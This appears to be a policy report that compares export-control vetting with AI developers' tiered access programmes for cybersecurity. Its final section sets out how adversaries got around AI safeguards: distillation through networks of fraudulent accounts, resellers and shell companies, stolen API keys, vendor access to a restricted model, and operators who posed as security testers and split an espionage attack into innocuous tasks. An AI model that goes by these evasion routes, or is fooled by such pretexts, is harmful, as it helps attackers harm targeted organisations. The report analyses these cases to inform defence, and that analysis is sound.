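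Prosecutions also come long after the alleged conduct. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) dates the alleged exports to 2023 and 2024. David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in such investigations, told Gerut that most take years to develop. The cases now in court are therefore mainly evidence about the checks that sellers used two or three years ago.

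BIS's end-use checks are a further source of evidence. Officials check whether exported goods are with the declared user and serve the declared purpose, as in the December 2025 inspection in the Supermicro case. BIS chooses many of these checks because something about the buyer or the shipment looks wrong, so the share with unfavourable results will normally be higher than the share of all buyers who divert goods. Staged inspections lower the figure, since officials may record a successful deception as a favourable result. An unfavourable result also doesn't necessarily mean diversion, because officials may have been unable to find the company or confirm its account.

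Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers (57 per cent) entered China, EconoTimes reports. For Hao Global, the share that got through was about 31 per cent by value. Authorities caught both schemes, and an undetected scheme may have got all its goods through.

### Trade with Russia after 2022

Trade statistics can include shipments that no prosecutor knows about. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and Britain cut off many exports to Russia. Economists can use customs records to compare the trade that stopped with the trade that was rerouted.

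Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian Roundabout*, studied exports from these three economies to Russia and to three of its trading partners, Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Direct exports to Russia fell steeply. Exports to the other three countries rose, especially of goods that Russia could no longer buy directly, which suggests that traders were sending those goods on to Russia. The increase was small compared with the fall in direct exports to Russia. This is good evidence that most of the lost trade was not rerouted through these three countries, but the study does not cover goods that reached Russia through larger economies such as China and Turkey.

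Russia's imports fell least for the goods its military most wanted. A US Senate report of September 2024, cited by Gerut, found that Russia imported $8.8 billion of the materials it needed for military production between January and October 2023. The Kyiv School of Economics reached almost the same total for what it calls battlefield goods, and calculated that this was only about 10 per cent below the level before sanctions. Imports of a wider group of critical components fell by about 29 per cent. The theory of ordeals would predict this pattern if military buyers were the most willing to bear the extra burden.

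These figures measure the value of imports. If smugglers charge more, the same money buys fewer goods. If prices rose by 40 per cent, for example, a 10 per cent fall in value would mean a 36 per cent fall in quantity (0.9 ÷ 1.4 = 0.64). Researchers at the Bank of Finland found in 2025 that Chinese exporters had raised their prices for controlled goods much more for buyers in Russia than for buyers elsewhere. So the sanctions reduced the quantity of imports by more than 10 per cent, though a state at war can afford high prices for a long time.

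Weapons recovered in Ukraine are direct evidence that components get past sanctions. Ukraine's National Agency for Corruption Prevention counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons and traced 72 per cent of them to the United States. The count doesn't measure how many components the sanctions kept out, and weapons makers may have bought some of the parts before 2022. Many were probably ordinary chips with civilian uses. Companies sell nearly a trillion chips a year, most of them cheap, and no seller can investigate every buyer of a part used in cars and washing machines. Restricted AI models come from a handful of developers with far fewer customers, so an adversary would find it harder to get past those developers than leakage in the ordinary chip trade suggests.

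In May 2023 BIS and FinCEN warned banks about customers that traded in high-priority goods, were outside the countries applying the controls, and had incorporated after Russia invaded Ukraine. They also warned about companies that had never received such goods from the United States before. Checking a company's age would have missed Hao Global, which was much older than its first chip order, but checking its trading history might have caught it. Both checks also flag honest new businesses, much as requiring past security work excludes newcomers to that field.

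### Remote workers with borrowed identities

North Korea earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names. These workers have to pass an employer's identity checks and usually an interview about their skills, so they resemble applicants to an AI programme more closely than chip smugglers do.

In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers. According to the Justice Department, the scheme earned more than $17 million and used the stolen identities of 68 Americans to defraud 309 American businesses and two foreign ones, an average of four or five companies per identity. Employers generally could not tell that someone was using the same identity elsewhere. A developer can look for repeated identities among its own applicants, but it would need to share information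 with other developers to notice an identity used with more than one of them.

In November 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from five people who had helped with similar schemes, which affected more than 136 American companies. Some of the five had supplied their own identities, so the name on the application belonged to a real person who had agreed to its use. Document checks work poorly in these cases because the document is genuine and its owner will vouch for it. Checks that compare the applicant's face with the document are harder to pass, particularly if the employer repeats them after hiring.

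KnowBe4, an American firm that specialises in security awareness training, disclosed in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean worker after four video interviews and a background check. The worker had used a real person's stolen identity, so the background check found nothing wrong. The company's monitoring system detected malicious software on the new employee's computer soon after the computer arrived, and security staff cut off the machine. Monitoring limited the damage because the worker did something conspicuous. Most of the workers in these prosecutions did the jobs they were paid for, sometimes for months, which left much less for monitoring to detect.

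None of these figures shows how many North Korean applicants employers rejected. But the cases show that a state with modest means can repeatedly place people in organisations that check identities, and that technical skill is weak evidence of good intentions.

### Fewer evaders, or better ones

One reading of this evidence is that controls raise costs and drive out weak evaders. The English case fits well, since three people with poor documents failed twice, and so do the fall in Russia's imports and the higher prices. Nvidia similarly argues that large computing systems need service and support, which it refuses to provide for diverted products. The Hao Global network sought around 7,000 chips, by The Wire China's estimate, whereas leading AI companies train their models on hundreds of thousands.

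The other reading is that controls leave the trade to organised groups. When weak smugglers drop out, the goods become scarcer and the remaining smugglers can charge more. Kelly allegedly wrote of "millions of dollars in profits per order". Profits on that scale can pay for real companies, rented warehouses and help from insiders, all of which appear in the Supermicro indictment. The chip market differs here from the simple admissions model in the theory section, where the number of well-resourced adversaries was fixed, because a restriction that creates a profitable black market may attract organised groups that would otherwise have had no interest.

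The two readings are compatible, because total smuggling can fall while the organised share of it grows. The available cases don't show that the organised share has grown. Grunewald's impression is that quite a lot of people smuggle opportunistically, including legitimate traders who discover that reselling chips pays better, which suggests the controls have not yet driven out the amateurs. The Supermicro case is much larger than the others, but a single case can't show a trend, and most of its allegations remain unproved.

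Which reading matters more depends on how much harm a small leak can do. If controls keep out 70 per cent of smuggled chips, a Chinese company has fewer chips to train with, and the policy has achieved much of its aim. Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, points out that small quantities may still be enough for research institutes or military users that run simulations, although Nvidia disputes that the Chinese military needs its products. Access to a restricted AI model is more like Heim's case, because one approved account can support a serious attack.

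Penalties on sellers could strengthen the first effect. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. A penalty of twice the value of the goods gives sellers a strong reason to check more carefully where their products go, and also a reason to refuse customers who are difficult to investigate, even honest ones.

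Governments have responded to diversion by tightening the rules for whole countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule would have caught the false Thai users in the English case and in Hsu's second order, because somebody would have had to apply to the government for a licence, but not Hsu's first order, in which an American company claimed to be buying for an American user. It also requires an honest laboratory in Brazil to obtain a licence for chips it could previously buy without one.

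## What AI companies require before granting restricted access

AI developers judge most applicants individually, under their own rules, whereas the chip rule of November 2026 is based mainly on the buyer's country. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run an access programme for cybersecurity, and as of December 2026 all three reserve their least restricted access for organisations.

### From one identity check to several tiers

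In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring businesses that used its models through an API, the interface for connecting software to a model, to supply a government identity document before they could use some advanced models. In February 2026, it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which checked individuals' identities automatically. OpenAI also ran an invitation-only programme for researchers who wanted more permissive models. In April 2026, it added tiers to Trusted Access for Cyber and gave customers in the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests. Trusted Access for Cyber was by then expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

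In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 Project Glasswing partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for flaws. In June it extended the offer to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Other security professionals could apply to the original Cyber Verification Program, which had a single level and covered other models.

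In October Anthropic replaced that single level with three tiers, all of which include newer versions of Mythos. Anthropic says Glasswing members, which it chose in spring, move into the highest tier without new approval for current models. Newcomers to that tier go through a full review.

### Anthropic's three tiers

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
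| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The tiers offer the same models but differ in how much the safeguards block. Every tier forbids some uses, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

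An individual needs a photo document, a paid plan and a description of the work, and may also need to take a selfie. Anthropic accepts original documents from most countries but not photocopies, digital driving licences or student cards, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*.

Organisations must attest that they have certain security controls. For Defense Access, they must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the tier requires a login method that resists phishing and no longer allows long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds accounts on the organisation's own internet domain, devices it controls, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

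These controls mostly protect an approved account from thieves or careless staff. They do little to show whether the applicant is honest, though they make applying harder.

For Specialized Access, an organisation must show it is authorised to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfer networks. It must also list what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government, and says most critical infrastructure operators do not need this tier.

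A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, so an honest one who sent the wrong document loses only a week.

### Four routes to Red Team Access

Anthropic lists different evidence for four kinds of applicant, and warns that having the right evidence doesn't guarantee approval.

An established security or penetration testing firm needs one of four proofs in its own name: a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities; a listing as an organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers; full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams; or a testing accreditation such as CREST or CHECK.

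A smaller testing firm without any of those proofs needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted test report, a redacted statement of work or a client reference from the last 12 months.

An in-house red team, which attacks its own employer's systems to find weaknesses, must first prove that the employer has a security programme. It can do this with the cybersecurity section of the employer's latest annual report, or with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report (both are outside assessments of security practice). It can also cite a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, if the programme has run for at least 12 months. Critical infrastructure operators can instead cite a security obligation in their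 sector, but must also supply their listing in the sector's registry.

The in-house team also names its leader, gives its approximate size and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It shows its skill through certified members, public research or a redacted internal report. A government red team supplies the same details about its people, approvals and skill, but doesn't have to prove that its agency has a security programme.

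The smallest eligible applicants face the heaviest burden, since a firm with an accreditation needs one proof and a firm without one needs four. Requiring four is a reasonable response to uncertainty, because four weak pieces of evidence may together be as good as one strong one. But a patient adversary can pay for three of the four (the registration, the public information and the certified staff).

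Individuals can't use any of these routes. A researcher with twenty CVE credits and no company is limited to Defense Access, while a firm with one recent credit in its own name can apply for Red Team Access.

Anthropic asks applicants to link to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or the issuer's own page, and says a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. This addresses the weakness that GAO investigators exploited by sending vendors forged licences. The method works for an accreditation or a CVE credit, which a third party publishes. It works less well for a redacted test report, because the applicant supplies it and the redactions may remove the details a reviewer would need to confirm it.

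### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue, the lower of OpenAI's two tiers. They must be at least 18, pass identity verification and have an eligible paid plan. They must also turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter login setting, and register at least one physical security key. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply, a month later than the deadline it had announced in August.

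OpenAI says that in regions where Daybreak is unavailable, it can't approve an account under its current identity and eligibility rules, however good the applicant's record. Applicants who fail verification may get another attempt, but support staff can't override the result or give details of the checks behind it. Withholding those details makes it harder for an impostor to learn what went wrong, but it also prevents an honest applicant from correcting a mistake.

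Organisations apply through a separate process, and an administrator must submit the application. OpenAI may ask about their security capabilities, the work they plan to do and the workspace they will use. It weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor favours a large security vendor over an equally trustworthy volunteer, because it measures how much good an applicant could do. A commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval.

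Daybreak Red, the higher tier, is for approved organisations. OpenAI's August announcement described both tiers as open to approved individuals, but individuals can no longer apply for Red. Some may hold it as an exception. Organisations in Red need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* rates Critical for cybersecurity. They can use it only from network addresses they have registered.

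Red access allows far more than Blue access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with its ordinary safeguards and only 2.0 per cent with Blue access, because Blue removes filters around the model but not the refusals it learned in training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

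These figures predate the GPT-6 models and cover only the most sensitive requests. Blue is more useful for tasks such as malware analysis and incident response. But individuals still get less access than organisations on newer models. For example, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Wrongly approving an individual for Blue should therefore do less harm than wrongly approving a company for Red, but an honest individual also benefits less.

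### Google's programme

Google launched its Fairwind Program for governments and trusted partners in September 2026 (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the defenders the program prioritises, and describes no route for individuals.

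Google runs background checks on applicants to verify their security history and examine their "record of ethical operations". This is closer to a check on character than anything in Anthropic's lists of documents. Google does not publish what counts as a good record, how far back it looks or how an organisation without a history can qualify. Both honest start-ups and new companies formed for a hostile purpose would have trouble showing such a record.

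Fairwind also gave selected defenders first access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Google opened another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to paying developers and businesses in November, according to *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026). Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* reports that Google is giving Japanese government agencies, banks and infrastructure operators early access to Carbon for Cyber, a version with stronger cybersecurity abilities.

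If a model later becomes generally available, a small defender left out of the programme is delayed rather than permanently excluded. The delay can still matter, because attackers may already know of the flaws that the model would have found.

### Owners, governments and the law

Anthropic's published list of business details does not cover ownership, so a company can meet its published document requirements without saying who controls it. In August, OpenAI described its check on organisations as a short step covering an identity document and basic company information. American banks, by contrast, must check who owns or controls a company. Either developer may still look into ownership during its review, particularly for the higher tiers.

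Anthropic considers some risks beyond the applicant's honesty. Under its October guidance, eligibility depends partly on the legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the capability and the risk that a government could compel access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An honest company can therefore fail to qualify because of its country or its clients. These criteria may catch a front company operating from a country where the state can demand cooperation, but they miss one registered in a country with a better reputation.

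OpenAI has a separate government version of its programme, limited to defensive work that supports an approved government mission, environment or protected infrastructure. Contractors may use it only for that work.

The obligations in these programmes are contractual. Anthropic says that identity verification in general helps it comply with legal obligations, but neither its cyber rules nor OpenAI's cite a law that requires the companies to vet security users. The US government helps review Specialized Access, which gives it influence over who is admitted, but this is not a legal standard that every developer must meet. By contrast, the US policy on synthetic DNA will make customer checks compulsory for orders from federally funded researchers.

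Approval for cybersecurity doesn't carry over to biology. Anthropic's safeguards on biological research apply in every tier of the Cyber Verification Program, so a laboratory that passes the program's checks would still face them.

### Conditions after approval

Besides retaining data, Anthropic by default requires human review of what its automated systems flag. In April, *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for the original programme, excluded organisations whose data Anthropic did not retain. Organisations exempt from retention for Anthropic's most capable models can now take part for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

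An exemption makes monitoring less of an obstacle to attackers, so the developer relies more on its initial judgement of the organisation. Exemptions can still be justified. For example, a bank's security team may handle details of security flaws that it can't safely let anyone else store.

The higher tiers also limit access to particular people. For Red Team and Specialized Access, an organisation can add only members of the team named in its application, and each must meet the security requirements. If an organisation exceeds the limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Google requires its partners to track which employees have access and how they use it.

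All three companies restrict resale:

| Company | Work for customers | Sharing or selling access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Separate approval for each service or product | Customers may not prompt the model or see its raw output |
| OpenAI | Through its partner programme | Forbidden without written consent |
| Google | Only internal security teams may use the cyber model | Forbidden |

Anthropic's rules require a company officer to sign off on each application. Under these rules, a managed service may give customers a finished report that its own staff have reviewed. Similarly, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that an approved partner's access doesn't pass to its customer.

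These rules address a problem also seen in the chip trade, where the buyer named on the order was often not the user. A ban on sharing gives the developer a clear reason to remove an account, and monitoring may expose an unusual pattern of use. But someone can still pass on a useful result in a report or from memory. The partner programmes also move part of the vetting to the partner, which has to decide whether its customer is genuine and has authorised the test.

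OpenAI's contract with organisations adds legal penalties. The August version treats false or misleading information on the application as a material breach and requires the customer to report changes. The customer is responsible for everything done with its approved credentials. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply.

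This uncapped liability gives a large company a strong reason to supervise its staff. It deters a shell company less, because a shell company has no assets to pay with and might dissolve before anyone made a claim. A small honest firm is in the worst position because it has assets to lose and may struggle to absorb the cost of one stolen credential. The terms exempt government bodies that cannot lawfully accept this clause.

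Anthropic and OpenAI can both withdraw access. OpenAI may suspend a customer without a refund, and its automated monitoring can temporarily cut off an account once suspicious activity passes a threshold. If an organisation gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user involved, after warnings and human review. Otherwise the whole organisation may lose access. Customers can appeal to have access restored before a seven-day period ends.

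Individuals can lose Blue access without misusing anything, for example by turning off the required login setting. They must then fix the problem, repeat identity verification and reapply, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI also removed some individuals after a fault in its own verification process.

### What each requirement costs

The table compares a front company with money and staff to a lone researcher with no company or employees. The ratings are judgements, because the rules don't give prices for most of these items.

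| Requirement | Front company | Lone researcher | Type of obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo document and selfie | A real person willing to apply | A few minutes, if the document and region qualify | Cheap |
| Paid plan and security key | Negligible | Small | Cheap |
| Registration at least a year old | A wait, unless the company already exists | Founding a company, then a wait | Slow |
| Public information about services | Small | Small | Cheap |
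| Two certified testers | Salaries and exams | Exams and a second person | Expensive |
| Managed devices, network limits, background checks | Part of an IT budget | Out of proportion for one person | Expensive |
| Recent client reference or test report | A real client or a convincing forgery | Low for a freelancer whose clients agree | Hard to buy if the reviewer confirms it |
| Accreditation or FIRST membership | Time, money and an outside body's approval | Mostly out of reach without a firm | Hard to buy |
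| Credit for a found vulnerability | Skilled staff and a real discovery | Often already earned, but not in a firm's name | Hard to buy |
| Data retention | Loss of secrecy | Loss of some client confidentiality | Depends on purpose |

The cheap requirements still deter some impulsive misuse, but they entirely exclude honest people who lack an accepted document.

Spence's condition is most likely to fail for the slow and expensive requirements. Most of them cost the same however many people share the access. Suppose, for illustration, that employing two certified testers costs $150,000 a year. A firm that fills all 75 Red Team places pays $2,000 per user, while a researcher who needs one place pays the full $150,000. A front company may not fill 75 places either, but it can treat the whole sum as the price of an operation. The requirement for a year-old registration delays an adversary who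 starts without one, but it would not have stopped Hao Global.

A public record of found vulnerabilities is much harder to buy, because the flaw must exist and somebody outside the firm publishes the credit. It favours the right applicants only to the extent that honest researchers are more likely to have one. The record proves skill, which state-backed hacking groups also have. It may also be getting weaker as evidence, because Anthropic (2026) says that finding vulnerabilities is easier than ever, so a recent credit takes less effort to earn. A series of credits over many years would be harder to assemble just for an application, but Anthropic requires only one from testing firms.

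Accreditation requires an outside body's approval, so an impostor must convince both that body and the AI company. But an assessment of technical competence or security procedures may reveal little about whom the firm works for, so a front company with real employees and clients could genuinely meet the accreditation standards.

The design of the upper tiers can make a front company more likely to get access than an honest person without an organisation, even if the company's own chance is small. Individuals can't obtain Red Team Access, and they have almost no chance of obtaining Daybreak Red because they can't apply for it. This doesn't establish adverse selection across the whole applicant pool, because the same rules also keep out individuals who intend misuse, and most organisations that apply may be honest. The problem also doesn't extend to Defense Access or Blue, where a researcher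 with a valid document and a supported address can apply directly.

AI companies can also help small defenders without lowering the requirements for access. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which uses its strongest models to run free, regular security scans on open-source projects that opt in. A maintainer gets the findings without needing a company, certified staff or direct access to a restricted model. This resembles Nichols and Zeckhauser's proposal to change the benefit so that it is worth less to impostors. OSS Scanner does much less for independent researchers who study other people's software, because they need to choose the target and direct the model.

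## How adversaries have reached restricted AI models so far

An adversary who wants a capable model can try to pass a developer's checks, get around them, or use a model that has none. In the cases that developers and governments have made public, adversaries mostly got around the checks or used models without them. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see only how its own models are used.

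### Copying models through fraudulent accounts

Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It reports that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of which were MiniMax's.

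Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies used resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to spot. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes further copying to seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them.

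| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day episode |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day episode |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

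These totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure, although better detection may explain part of the increase. The account numbers can't be added together because some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The other two companies, MiniMax and SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations in a joint warning about "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". According to MeriTalk, the agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. CyberScoop reports that the companies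 allegedly spread their requests across different accounts and platforms.

A White House memo in April, quoted by Lawfare, had already referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". In a February memo to a House committee, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation, according to written testimony by Yusuf Mahmood. The agencies may have drawn on the AI companies' findings, so these accusations are not fully independent.

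The copiers got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and account controls, but they did not need to pass a verification programme. All the attacks in the September report targeted generally available models. Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public.

Copying at this scale also takes many more accounts than an attacker with verified access might need. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million requests a day through some 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Such a campaign would be much more expensive if the developer required a different verified person behind each account. An attacker may need only one account, and so can spend far more on making it convincing.

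Anthropic's February announcement suggests that impostors have posed as security researchers. The company said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and "security research programs", which it called the pathways people most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It did not say what those research programmes had checked, or whether they unlocked anything that ordinary customers couldn't use, so the announcement doesn't establish that anyone deceived the Cyber Verification Program.

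Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' output. One of these users, who Anthropic judged was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. Even a perfect identity check on the account holder would not have identified that user.

Anthropic can require suspicious accounts to verify their identity and bans those that fail. When one developer tightens its controls, misuse can move elsewhere. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity abilities but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

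### Foreign subsidiaries and hidden owners

A company that can't buy access at home may be able to buy it through a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) said that firms from unsupported countries were still using its services this way. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could truthfully give a local address and registration. The Decoder cites a *Financial Times* report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore serve to get around controls and acquire American technology.

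In September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported country, wherever they operate. The ban includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries. For example, if a Chinese company owned all of a Singapore holding company that owned 60 per cent of a German start-up, the start-up would be ineligible.

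Anthropic reasons that a government can force these companies to share data or help its intelligence services, even if their staff would rather not. The rule therefore excludes even subsidiaries that don't intend to misuse a model. The rule covers access to Claude in general, so the subsidiaries that prompted it had not passed a programme for restricted capabilities.

Such a rule works only if the developer finds out who the owners are. MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company that had no obvious link to it and did not disclose the relationship. The service sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese model, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic took this as evidence that MiniMax had created the service to collect conversations for training.

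This is the closest parallel in Anthropic's reports to the front companies in chip smuggling. A check of the shell company's declared ownership would probably have found nothing wrong, although its choice of products was suspicious. But Anthropic describes the company as a reseller and does not say that it applied for verified access.

### Scientists who used resellers

In the September report, Anthropic describes five cases of biological research with possible uses in weapons. All of them involved people who evaded its ban on unsupported countries. It does not accuse the scientists of intending harm.

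In the first case, a platform served dozens of life scientists, some of them connected to military institutions. The platform used a service that retained no data, which hid the content of the scientists' requests. Anthropic's filters blocked requests for help with a grant application to study how a virus could become more dangerous. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform.

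Another reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research with Claude Opus 5. In a third case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined the work to its weakest ones. Anthropic judged that the models' help was mainly clerical.

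None of these users had to pass a verification programme for biology. Anthropic concludes that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. It says developers will need information about accounts and institutions, and will need to retain enough data to identify misuse.

These cases are stronger evidence for retaining data than for checking institutions. Several of these researchers apparently worked at real laboratories on state-supported projects, so a reviewer who asked only whether they were genuine scientists would probably have approved them. A rule based on location would have excluded them, but it would also have excluded colleagues doing harmless work. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

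### Stolen credentials

Someone who steals an approved customer's credentials can use that customer's access without applying for it. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen API keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The attacker got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, used one stolen key for about three weeks.

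The thieves took these keys from Anthropic's customers. The thieves' requests then appeared to come from the keys' rightful owners, who also paid for them. The keys gave access to models that had no verification programme, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos.

The same kind of theft could threaten approved accounts. Anthropic requires organisations in its programme to replace their keys at least every seven days, which would interrupt a theft like the one that lasted three weeks, unless the thief could also steal the new keys. Replacing keys would do little about an exploit the thief had obtained on the first day.

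A Russian-speaking criminal group tried to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to the model, all of which failed. Anthropic says some groups look for restricted models through suppliers, evaluators and "trusted access programs". It gives examples of attacks on suppliers, but no example of a trusted access programme approving an attacker.

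The same criminal group got past identity checks on other online services by taking over sessions after real people had verified themselves. A developer can reduce this risk by repeating the check later or by tying the account to a physical security key, as OpenAI does for individuals.

These thefts did not require a front company, staff or a plausible business history, so adversaries who could never pass a business check can still use credential theft. This reduces the advantage well-resourced groups have in the application process.

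### A contractor's access to Claude Mythos

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a handful of people in a private online chat had used Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, since the day Anthropic announced it. One member was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group also relied on information from an earlier leak. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

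Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. If the report is accurate, the group bypassed the vetting of Project Glasswing partners. Stricter vetting would not have stopped it, because the weakness was in how Anthropic and its suppliers controlled their own people and systems. The alleged help from insiders in the Supermicro case exposed a similar weakness.

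### Attackers who said they were testers

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented case of a false purpose. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. A few of the attacks succeeded. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps.

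The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. They also divided the attack into tasks that looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained, then spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts.

Anthropic describes no verification programme in this case, so the operators did not have to prove where they worked. They exploited the weakness Wybitul identified, that a model can't confirm what a user types about an employer. Verified access would have forced them to document their story. This would have stopped a group with nothing to back it up, but a state-backed group might have registered a security firm and hired staff.

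Some attackers also have real security experience. In its September report, Anthropic describes an espionage operation by Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha. One operator had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive role at another. Using automated research, the group found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in network equipment in one month. A ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have earned legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that it had also broken into and extorted.

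Developers treat evidence such as credit for finding a vulnerability as a sign of honest work, but a skilled attacker could earn that credit by reporting one flaw and keeping others secret.

AI has narrowed the gap between what strong and weak attackers can do. Anthropic reports that lone individuals now run campaigns that recently required teams, and that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that high-risk actors stood out by how they orchestrated AI, and no longer by technical skill.

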